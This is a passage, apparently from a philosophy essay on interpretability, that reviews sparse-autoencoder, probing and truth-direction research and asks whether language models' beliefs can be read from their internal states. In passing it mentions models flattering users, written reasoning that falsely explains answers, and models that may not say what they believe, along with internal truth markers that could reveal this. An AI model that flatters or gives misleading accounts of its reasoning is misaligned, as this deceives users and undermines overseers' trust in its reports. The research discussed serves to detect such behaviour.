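The pattern in the table, where fewer active features are better, holds only up to a point. A dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature would then be active for each text, so the code would be as sparse as possible. Ayonrinde and colleagues give its length as 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006. They seem to have multiplied where the formula adds. Even the lower figure is more than the 1,405 bits for the ordinary autoencoder, and the dictionary would be impossibly large.

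They also tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. The features looked like whole digits from the training data when very few were active, and like dots or small fragments when many were. The shortest description came from an autoencoder in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. This is encouraging because a person would pick roughly the same features, but digits are much simpler than language.

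We can also use description length to decide when a combination should have its own feature. Suppose 10% of inputs are blue and 10% are square, and the two are independent. Recording separately whether each feature is active takes 0.94 bits per input on average. If we add a third feature for "blue square", so that no two are ever active together, fewer features are active on average but the record takes 0.95 bits. If 8% of inputs are instead both blue and square, the third feature reduces the record from 0.94 bits to 0.69, so it is worth adding.

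Ordinary autoencoders don't make this comparison, because the sparsity penalty rewards the combined feature in both cases. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) investigated how this affects real dictionaries. They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, then moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Adding a feature unlike anything in the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller dictionary had been missing information. For example, the 1,536-feature dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the 768-feature one had nothing similar.

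Other features in the larger dictionaries were finer divisions or combinations of features in the smaller ones. To break them down, Leask and colleagues trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features instead of on activations. A feature for Albert Einstein combined simpler ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E, among others. Given descriptions of the simpler features, GPT-4o-mini picked the right original from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the simpler features explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they don't fully account for the original features.

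Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of features that can't be divided further. This counts against a single inventory of a network's features, but it doesn't make the features unreal. Patterns at several scales can be real at once, as in the example of the height of the sea surface. But we can't say how many features a layer has until we specify what the features are for.

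### Do two autoencoders find the same features?

Each training run starts with random weights that depend on a *seed*. If the features belong to the network, changing the seed shouldn't change them much.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model built for research. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. Then they paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. A feature counted as shared if it had the same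 partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

Only 42% of the features were shared. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the others. At least one of these features was meaningful. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but the feature matched with it in another run was almost at right angles to it.

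Gerasimov and colleagues followed this up on a larger scale. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 64 active features out of 16,384, and counted how often each feature reappeared in the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Roughly half the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs. About 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. More training reduced the unstable share, but it was still around 8% after ten billion tokens.

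Their higher figures don't contradict those of Paulo and Belrose, who used a stricter matching criterion, a different model and a dictionary twice as large. Both groups found that autoencoders with the original sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK ones. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, fewer than 1% of the features from the original-penalty autoencoders were unstable. But these autoencoders reconstructed the activations less accurately, so a researcher can't simply choose the most consistent method.

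The individual directions of the unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activations each time. This can happen because different sets of directions can cover the same space. For example, one person can describe positions on a flat map by measuring distances north and east, while another describes the same positions by measuring north-east and north-west.

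Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data, where they knew the true features. Of 100 features, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the autoencoders found the plane. As with Davidson's temperature scales, the fact about the network is what all acceptable choices of directions share, here the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

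### What if the network knows nothing?

Agreement between runs could also come from the text fed to the network. A good control is to look for features in an untrained network.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of various sizes and on copies with random weights. For each of 100 features sampled from every autoencoder, a language model wrote an explanation of what activated the feature. The language model then used the explanation to judge whether the words marked in new examples were the ones that activated the feature. A feature counted as interpretable if these judgments were accurate.

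In many cases, especially in the larger models, the features of the random networks scored about as well as those of the trained ones. But the method did little better than chance when Heap and colleagues replaced each token's input with fresh random noise every time the token occurred. So the scores reflected something real, though not anything the network had learned. If a word always enters a network as the same list of numbers, some trace of it will probably survive even random processing, and an autoencoder can then find a feature for that word.

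The features differed in how abstract they were. Features in later layers of trained networks tended to respond to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of a feature for a topic or a grammatical role, while those in random networks mostly kept responding to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues also cite an earlier study of chess games, in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

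Stability across seeds distinguishes trained networks from those with random weights better than interpretability does. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although some features still had convincing explanations.

Another control leaves the language model unchanged and limits what the autoencoder can learn. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept parts of an autoencoder at or near random values and trained the rest. One version fixed the decoder's directions, another let each direction change only while its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above, and a third fixed the encoder's weights. The restricted autoencoders explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for ordinary ones, and scored 0.87 for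 interpretability, compared with 0.90.

The second version is less random than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a good deal of room for learning. But researchers who compare features across seeds count two directions as the same feature if their cosine is above 0.7, and by that standard every feature in the second version is still the random one it started as.

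Korznikov and colleagues suggest that ordinary autoencoders may also stay close to their random starting points. This can't be true of all the features in the autoencoders that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2, because half of them reappeared in nearly every run, and features that stayed where they started would differ from seed to seed. The suggestion may be more accurate for larger dictionaries, which Paulo and Belrose found to be less consistent. Korznikov and colleagues used dictionaries of at least 73,728 features.

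They also showed that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. They made artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers, from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four kinds of autoencoder all explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

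### What happens when researchers change a feature?

A feature could meet all these conditions without affecting anything the network does. Researchers test for an effect by intervening, for example by setting the feature's strength to zero and watching how the output changes. This is the same test of causation that Dennett proposed for beliefs.

Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with reconstructions that left out some of the features, and measured how well the model still predicted the next token. Stable features are active more than twice as often as unstable ones, so the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable features still harmed predictions much more than removing the unstable ones, which made little difference. Stable features also tend to reach higher strengths when active, which may explain part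 of the gap. Still, the result is good evidence that the features that reappear are mostly the ones that matter to the model's predictions.

Removing or editing a feature can show that it affects a model's output, but this is weaker evidence that features are the right units. Removing any direction that carries a large part of the activation will do damage. Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether researchers could use features to make precise, targeted edits to what a model does. Restricted autoencoders, whose directions were not trained freely, scored 0.73, and ordinary ones scored 0.72. With tens of thousands of directions available, some probably allow a given edit even without free training, so random directions may allow similar edits.

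Finding the same features in networks that started from different random weights would be better evidence than agreement between autoencoders on a single network. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Junxuan Wang and colleagues (2025), who found corresponding features in language models with different architectures. Leask and colleagues describe an older test that doesn't use features, in which researchers replace some layers of one network with layers from another. If the combined network still works well, the two original networks probably represent information in similar ways. But networks trained on similar text may share a feature only because the text contains the pattern, so these comparisons need an untrained control too.

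### Can a readout find something that isn't there?

Sparse autoencoders extract features that researchers haven't specified in advance. Often, though, a researcher already has a feature in mind, such as the subject of a sentence, and trains a readout to find it in the activations. But a powerful readout can compute the feature itself instead of detecting one that the network already represents.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show how serious this can be in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. One of their tasks is to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. A simple algorithm would work out whether the names occur in the order A, B, A or A, B, B, then use that order to choose the answer. To test whether a network uses this algorithm, researchers need a map that picks out the part of its internal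 state that supposedly represents the order. They run the network on one sentence, replace that part with the corresponding part from its run on another sentence, and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

This test requires the supposed representation to affect the output. Even so, Sutter and colleagues prove that if nothing restricts the map, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. Roughly, if every input leaves the network in a different state, the map can recover the input from the state, compute what the algorithm would do, and output a new state that produces the required answer. A long enough table could be used in much the same way to claim that a stone was playing chess.

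The proof shows only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a reasonable amount of data. Experiments suggest that people often can. Using maps built from neural networks, Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores on the names task from Pythia models with random weights, even though those models can't do the task. But in a task about whether pairs of inputs were equal, one candidate algorithm never scored much above 50%, which they attribute to the map not being powerful enough.

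Trained networks needed simpler maps. For the largest Pythia model tested, an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly before and throughout training. As training went on, maps with one or two layers also reached perfect scores. A linear map, which only multiplies numbers by fixed weights and adds them up, came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. This fits Millhouse's idea that a pattern is more real the shorter its interpretation.

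We can account for this with another two-part code, made up of the readout and the corrections to its mistakes. Suppose 10,000 sentences are evenly divided between the two orders, and we want to send the order of each one to someone who already has the activations. A plain list takes 10,000 bits. A linear readout from 768 numbers has 768 weights, which take 6,144 bits at 8 bits each. If it is right 95% of the time, the corrections take 2,864 bits, so the total is 9,008 bits, which saves 992. A readout with a million weights takes eight million bits, so even if it never made a mistake, it would save nothing until we had more than eight million sentences.

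Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed a method of this kind in 2020, *minimum-description-length probing*. A probe is a model trained to predict a property from a network's activations. The sender can transmit the labels in batches, retraining the probe after each batch and using it to encode the next one in fewer bits, so no one has to decide how many bits to count for each weight. If the probe needs many examples before it predicts well, the early batches stay long, which makes the total message longer.

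With enough data, though, even a very long readout saves more bits than it takes to describe. This could happen with an untrained network too, because its activations preserve the sentence, and the order of the names is easy to compute from the sentence. To say that the network itself computed the order, we should require the readout to be simpler than a program that computes it directly from the text. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers who use probes never settled how to balance a readout's accuracy against its complexity.

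### Black and white, or mine and theirs?

Many researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear readouts, which can't compute much themselves. But a linear readout can miss a feature if the researcher describes it in the wrong terms.

The best-known example is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. The researchers trained the network only on lists of moves, without giving it a board or the rules, and it learned to predict legal next moves. They then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Non-linear probes did this well, but linear ones did poorly. When the researchers changed the activations so that the probes read a different board, the network's predictions changed to suit the new board. The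 network seemed to represent the board non-linearly.

Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe works very well if it instead classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). These categories suit the network's task because the rules are the same for both players, and whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it.

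The colours look non-linear because a disc's colour depends on the product of two variables, and a linear probe can only take a weighted sum of them. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs, and let t be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc is black when m × t = 1 and white when m × t = −1. A linear probe computes am + bt + c, which would have to be positive for black and negative for white. A disc is black when m and t are both 1 or both −1, and the sums for these two cases add up to 2c. A disc is white when one is 1 and the other is −1, and the sums for those two cases also add up to 2c. Since 2c can't be both positive and negative, no linear probe can read the colour from m and t.

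The board was in the activations all along, much as the stripes were still in Dennett's frame after someone rewrote it in hexadecimal. Counting bits handles this case better than banning all non-linear readouts. Reading the colours takes one extra multiplication per square, but the same instruction covers the whole board, so it adds very little to the description. By that standard, the board is a real pattern in the activations whichever categories we use, though "mine" and "theirs" give a slightly shorter description.

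Some representations really are non-linear, rather than linear ones described in the wrong way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols using clearly non-linear representations. It also reports that nobody had yet found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Language models may not have any, or researchers may have missed them because they have mostly searched with linear tools.

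## Can a network's beliefs be read from its internal states?

Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that becomes active when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge or a picture shows it. When they amplified the feature, the model kept talking about the bridge. This is good evidence that the model has something like a concept of the bridge, but it doesn't show whether the model believes anything about it. A belief requires a whole proposition, such as that the bridge is large, and the right attitude to it.

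David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains why we need to know both how a network combines concepts and what attitude it takes to the result. If features for "kill" and "humans" are active, the network could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". If it represents an earthquake in some city, we still need to know whether it believes the earthquake happened or has it as a goal. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, similarly distinguish having features from connecting them. To represent that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, a model has to link its feature for Jordan to its feature for basketball players, and a list of active features doesn't show that link.

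### A log of thoughts

Chalmers wants researchers to build a *thought logger*, a system that takes a full specification of a network and lists its propositional attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. A complete log is impossible, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers suggests logging only the most important attitudes, or only the occurrent ones (those active at the time). In a network, occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and dispositional ones (those held but not currently active) in the weights. A tool that reads activations while a model discusses football would therefore miss its belief that Paris is the capital of France.

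Reading a network's beliefs from its internal states is a version of a problem that the philosopher David Lewis set in 1974. Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes and desires. Nobody will ever know that much about a person, but researchers know nearly everything about the computations in a network. They lack a theory of which computations amount to which beliefs. According to Chalmers, most existing theories of what internal states represent rely on information, use or both. An information theory holds that a state represents cats if it reliably occurs when there are cats, while a use theory holds that it represents cats if it leads to behaviour appropriate to cats.

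Chalmers avoids the question of whether networks have minds by looking for "generalized" propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. Even a thermostat has these, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. So a successful thought logger wouldn't by itself show that a network has beliefs in the sense that Ana does. Chalmers's approach is close to Dennett's early remark that we could call the chess computer's states "Intentional whatnots" and make the same predictions.

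### What existing methods can log

One of the four methods Chalmers reviews is *causal tracing*, which is used to look for where a network holds a fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues gave the language model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completed with "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave this answer. Next, they restored the original activations in one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Some of the most important were in a middle layer. Researchers can alter that layer to make a model say that the tower is in Rome, and the model will then also advise people to fly to Rome to see it.

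The edit is fragile, though it looks like a change of belief. Someone who had come to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", but the edited model doesn't. The method also tests only one fact at a time, and the researcher has to choose it beforehand.

Probes can read propositions too. Belinda Li and colleagues trained a network on descriptions of a miniature world, then trained probes to read from its activations whether, for example, the chest contained the key. Ordinarily each proposition needs its own probe. Jiahai Feng and colleagues reduced this problem by training one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name belongs with which country. Together they can identify that Greg lives in Italy and someone else lives in France. This method comes closest to recovering the structure of a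 proposition, but it works only for the kinds of proposition the researchers anticipated.

Sparse autoencoders don't have that limitation, because nobody chooses the features in advance. The largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, of which around 100 were active at a time. But most of the interpretable features seem to stand for concepts, and some labels overstate what the features represent. For example, a feature labelled "sycophancy" is active when the model flatters someone, but people can flatter without having the concept of sycophancy.

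The fourth method is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This reasoning is written in sentences, so it already contains propositions, and it sometimes includes explicit goals and probabilities. But it is often a false account of why the model answered as it did, and it can leave out a great deal.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for beliefs inside language models because the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't work on models. We can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting her choose which one to win a dollar on, but a language model can't collect the dollar and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein instead look for an internal feature that distinguishes sentences the model treats as true from those it treats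 as false, and that the model uses in deciding what to write.

They propose four conditions, which Millière and Buckner (2026) summarise in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The last column gives an example of how a supposed marker of truth might fail each condition.

| Condition | What it requires | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state tracks the truth. | It often marks "Paris is in France" as false. |
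| Coherence | The states fit together logically and in meaning. | It marks a sentence and its negation as true. |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works in different domains. | A probe trained on cities fails on arithmetic. |
| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its output. | Changing the state makes no difference to the answers. |

Herrmann and Levinstein think that the better a state meets these conditions, the more helpful it is to treat it as a belief. Two of the conditions resemble tests for real patterns. Uniformity is a kind of projectibility, and the use condition is the test by intervention. Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that all believers must have states that meet these conditions, and they grant that many accounts of belief don't require them. They recommend looking for such states in language models because researchers can see so much of what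 happens inside the models.

### How far does a truth probe carry over?

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that could distinguish true from false statements using a model's activations. Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. Millière and Buckner suggest that the probes had learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as being a simple, positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

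Later work was more encouraging. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that larger models have a direction for truth that carries over to new topics and sentence structures. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that the failure on negations came more from the models than from the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations, using Llama models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. They measured each probe's *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe gets every comparison backwards. They counted any probe above 0.5 as successful, even one at 0.51. Their probes carried over well to simple logical variations and less well to sets of general-knowledge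 questions.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that whether a network's beliefs can be read from its internal states depends on the layer. They tested four small Llama and Gemma models on nine kinds of statement, from "The city of Paris is in France" to equations with three operations. For each kind, they trained a separate linear probe at every layer. In the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, the probes for simple statements about cities were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But from layer 4 to layer 10, their AUROC on the negated statements was about 0, meaning that they ranked almost all the false statements above the true ones.

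A probe could get this result by detecting whether the city and the country belong together, as the next table shows.

| Statement | Is it true? | Do the city and country match? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Australia | Yes | No |

For the first two statements, the match and the truth always agree, so it's impossible to distinguish them using the training data. For the last two, they always disagree. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lies along a direction that reverses for negated statements, and how much lies along one that tracks truth in both affirmative and negated statements. The shares were about 38% and 10% at layer 7, and about 33% each at layer 12. By the middle layers the general truth direction was dominant, and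 the original probe worked on negations too.

The information is present even when the AUROC is 0. We could make the early probe almost perfect by reversing its output whenever a statement contains "not", and that rule takes very few bits to state. But then we, rather than the network, would be working out whether the statement is true, using a match that the network has found. The network itself combines the match with the negation only in the middle layers.

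The direction is less general for statements that require more processing. Truth could be read only from later layers for arithmetic and for statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. Probes also generalized much less well to statements that take several steps to check. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the direction, though it could also help a probe generalize to other factual statements. So these models meet the coherence condition for simple negations, at least in some layers, but they don't meet the uniformity condition very well, though larger models may do better.

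Poulis and colleagues compared directions and tested probes on new tasks but didn't change the activations, so these results don't settle whether the models use the direction. In earlier work on this question, Marks and Tegmark reported that they could make a model treat a true statement as false, or the reverse, by intervening on its activations. To call this a change in belief, we would want it to affect other behaviour too. For example, someone who stops believing that Paris is in France should also give different travel advice.

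### The facts, or the network's view of them?

Researchers usually train truth probes on statements they have labelled true or false. A probe with a perfect score therefore matches their labels even where the model is wrong. Because beliefs can be false, a good belief detector should sometimes mark a false statement as one the model takes to be true.

Suppose a model judges 1,000 statements and gets 900 right. Probe A always agrees with the facts, so it predicts 90% of the model's judgments. Probe B agrees with the model's judgments 97% of the time, including when the model is wrong. If Probe B's misses are unrelated to the model's errors, it agrees with the facts only about 88% of the time. Probe A would therefore score higher on a test against the facts, even though Probe B is much more informative about what the model takes to be true.

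Millière and Buckner describe an experiment that could identify a mistaken representation. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers can check whether a probe classifies the subject as plural at that point, then shift the activation towards singular while leaving everything else alone. If the model now writes the right verb, it probably made the error because it represented the subject wrongly. Researchers could try the same with a model's factual mistakes. Millière and Buckner add that we can't call a state mistaken without a theory of what it is *supposed* to represent. They look for this in the training that selected the state for its contribution to a task.

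### Representations without a settled will

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models have robust inner representations of the world, whichever leading theory of representation one accepts. Some of their evidence comes from outside board games. For example, linear probes can recover the locations of cities and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2 models. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words become active before it starts the line that will end with one of them. These findings are good evidence that models represent places and plan words, but weaker evidence that they have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein say in a note that they can't fully answer whether models also tag sentences as true or false.

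They think beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act. Dennett and Davidson would agree, since for them the pattern in behaviour matters most. Fodor needs something similar, because on his view a representation counts as a belief only if it plays the right part in producing behaviour.

Models that work as coding agents seem to have such dispositions. They divide a large task into smaller ones, write and test code, and change their approach when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein point out, as reasons for doubt, that the user sets the goal and that each session starts without memory of the last. Neither point seems decisive, because an employee who does what her manager asks may still want to finish the job, and a man who forgets everything overnight still has beliefs during the day.

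They consider instability the most serious problem. If a small change in the wording of a question makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to say that one set of beliefs and desires explains its behavior. They offer two possible replies. The first is that each conversation creates a new agent with its own beliefs and desires. We would then have very little data about each agent, as we would about a belief that a person held for only half a minute.

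The second reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and tells people different things because it doesn't always say what it believes. But without some independent sign that the model is lying, this explanation could fit any set of answers. A reliable internal marker of truth would provide that sign. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that it is an open question whether models have robust dispositions to act, and they expect internal evidence to be especially helpful to people who think of beliefs as inner representations.

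### Does interpretability need behaviour?

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal methods are too fragile to identify beliefs on their own. Researchers tend to look for the concepts they already have, as the Othello researchers did when they first looked for black and white discs. A probe for truth might instead be tracking what is reasonable, or what most experts believe, since the same statements usually have all three properties.

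Their main example is the difference between belief and *acceptance*, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept something is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. Suppose Ana thinks it probably won't rain on Saturday, but she is organising a wedding and plans everything as if it will. Her plans are consistent and the assumption guides them, so it could pass several of Herrmann and Levinstein's tests. We can tell the assumption isn't a belief because it depends on what is at stake. If she were only planning a walk, she wouldn't make it on the same evidence. Friedman and Duede doubt that existing probes can detect this difference.

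They recommend studying how models behave as researchers vary the instructions, the tools, the earlier conversation and the training. For example, Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable cutlery. Some models then debated the question or read about it. Afterwards, their stated views had shifted significantly, and their choices had shifted too.

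This result matters to anyone deciding how far to trust a model after a long conversation. But the experiment doesn't show whether the models' beliefs changed or their answers merely matched what they had read. Friedman and Duede accept that one can describe the result without mentioning beliefs, and they think many practical questions about models can be answered without settling questions about mental states. That position is reasonable for a safety tester, but it leaves the question about belief unanswered.

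Friedman and Duede's argument is more persuasive as a case for combining behavioural and internal evidence, which they also support. Researchers could raise the stakes of a task without giving a model any new evidence, and watch both its behaviour and its internal direction for truth. If the behaviour changed and the direction didn't, the direction would look more like a belief and the behaviour more like acceptance, a difference that behaviour alone wouldn't reveal. Friedman and Duede also ask for *severe* tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Negated statements test a truth probe much better than affirmative statements about cities, which aren't a severe test because a probe that only matches cities with countries would also pass.

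### Words that a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) start from a model's output instead of from labelled facts. They use a tool called the *Jacobian lens* to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much a slight change in each input to a system changes each output. In *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, Bownds (2026) explains that the lens measures how an activation affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the *J-space*.

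They compare the J-space to the brain's global workspace. According to global workspace theory in neuroscience, a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning while the rest stays automatic. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the scientists who developed that theory, place the J-space in a band of intermediate layers in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Whether the J-space has anything to do with consciousness is a separate question from whether it contains beliefs, since Ana believes that this is the 21st century even when she isn't conscious of the thought.

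The J-space has a clear advantage over a truth probe as a place to look for beliefs. The lens selects representations by their effects on what the model writes, so it doesn't pick up information that the model never uses. It also doesn't require anyone to label statements as true or false first. But as Bownds describes it, the lens identifies concepts, so it faces the problem that Chalmers raised about features. It may find "Paris" and "Australia" whether the model is about to assert that Paris is in Australia or to deny it.

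A person can also be ready to say something without believing it, as actors often are. To find beliefs in the J-space, researchers would have to work out which concepts belong together in a proposition, and then whether the model treats that proposition as true when it does something other than talk. Even then, they might find only what Dennett calls opinions. Juliet, the philosophy professor, can always state her view that all races are equally intelligent, but it doesn't control how she grades.

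## Does interpretability settle the dispute with Fodor or move it?

Suppose researchers looking for beliefs inside a language model find an internal state that marks what the model takes to be true. It still does so for new topics and negated statements, and changing it changes what the model does. Fodor's followers would probably say that he was right. Dennett's followers could reply that we count this state as real only because it helps us predict the model, which is what he always said about beliefs.

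Discoveries like this could affect the dispute in four ways. They might dissolve it by showing that inner states and beliefs are real in the same sense. They might move it, leaving only the question of whether the pattern in behaviour matches a pattern inside. They could vindicate Fodor if the inner states have parts that combine according to their form. Or they could favour giving up talk of beliefs if features predict behaviour better and are practical to use.

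### Are features more real than beliefs?

One argument for dissolving the dispute is that researchers decide whether a feature is real by much the same tests that Dennett and his successors apply to beliefs. They check whether the feature shortens the description of the activations, whether it reappears when they train a new autoencoder with a different seed, and whether changing it changes the output. Like a belief on Dennett's account, a feature also isn't a separate physical part that someone could remove.

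Fodor's own symbols are patterns too. In *Language of Thought* (1997), Aydede works out what it takes for physical objects to serve as symbols. Each type of symbol needs a criterion, which can be met by any of several unrelated physical conditions, as long as nothing meets the criteria for two types at once. For example, a 1 in a computer might be a voltage in one component and a magnetised spot in another, and both are 1s because the machine treats them alike. A realist who wanted beliefs to be more real than patterns would therefore have to reject symbols as well.

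Symbols have to meet a stricter standard than features, because a procedure for reading them should succeed almost every time. Features vary in strength and their directions overlap, so a feature could be real by Dennett's criterion and still be too indistinct to serve as a symbol.

A more serious problem is that people can agree about what makes something real and still disagree about which real thing a belief is. The bars in a printed frame and the line of code that produced them are both real, but they are different things. Fodor identifies Ana's belief with a state inside her, and Dennett identifies it with a pattern in what she does. Even if both are equally real, they can disagree about whether Block's conversation machine has beliefs, because it has the behaviour without the usual internal workings. Features therefore help Dennett answer the complaint that patterns are less than fully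 real, but they don't refute Fodor's theory of belief.

### How long is the map?

In 1981 Dennett distinguished the pattern in a believer's behaviour from a possible second pattern inside the head with roughly the same structure. Researchers can look for the second pattern in a neural network by writing a rule that maps its internal states to the beliefs they would attribute to it from its behaviour. They can then measure the length of the rule in bits.

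Suppose researchers attribute to a model attitudes toward 1,000 propositions, and check in 50 situations per proposition whether the model acts as if the proposition were true. If yes and no are equally common, a plain record of the results takes 50,000 bits. A linear readout from an activation of 4,096 numbers takes 32,768 bits, at 8 bits per weight. If one readout works for all the propositions and is right 95% of the time, correcting its errors takes another 14,320 bits. For someone who already has the activations, the total is about 2,900 bits less than the plain record. If every proposition needs its own readout, the readouts alone take nearly 33 million bits.

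So the map is short only if the same rule works for many beliefs. It also has to keep working when the topic, instructions or wording change. The truth probes tested so far keep working for simple negations in some layers, but they work much less well for statements that take several steps to check.

Experiments can answer this question, but the answer may not settle the dispute. If the map is short and stable, Dennett and Fodor have little left to argue about, because the inner state that Fodor wanted exists and the pattern that Dennett wanted comes with it. If the map is hopelessly long but the behaviour is still easy to predict, the original dispute remains, because Dennett will say that the model has beliefs anyway and Fodor will say that it has none.

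Researchers can change a network's states to find out which are steps in a process, as programmers can with a chess program but psychologists mostly can't with people. If some of those steps don't represent anything that resembles a belief, Fodor can't dismiss them as marginal cases.

### What the parts have to do

Even a short map wouldn't establish a language of thought, because a network could represent each proposition with a separate state that has no parts. Aydede takes two requirements for a language of thought from Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Complex representations must be built from simpler ones, so that the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement, and the system's operations must respond to that structure. For example, a rule for inferring "A" from "A and B" has to work whatever A and B are.

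In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) defend the further condition, quoted by Aydede, that a classical part must occur whenever the whole does. Written sentences meet it, since nobody can write "John loves Mary" without writing "John".

Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990) describes a way for networks to represent structure that doesn't clearly meet this requirement. He began the work as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. In his scheme, each item is a vector (a list of numbers), and so is each role an item can fill. To put an item into a role, the network multiplies every number in the item by every number in the role, which gives their *tensor product*. It then adds up the products for all the roles.

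A small example, which leaves out the verb, shows how this works. Let

John = (1, 2), Mary = (3, 1), lover = (0.6, 0.8), loved = (0.8, −0.6)

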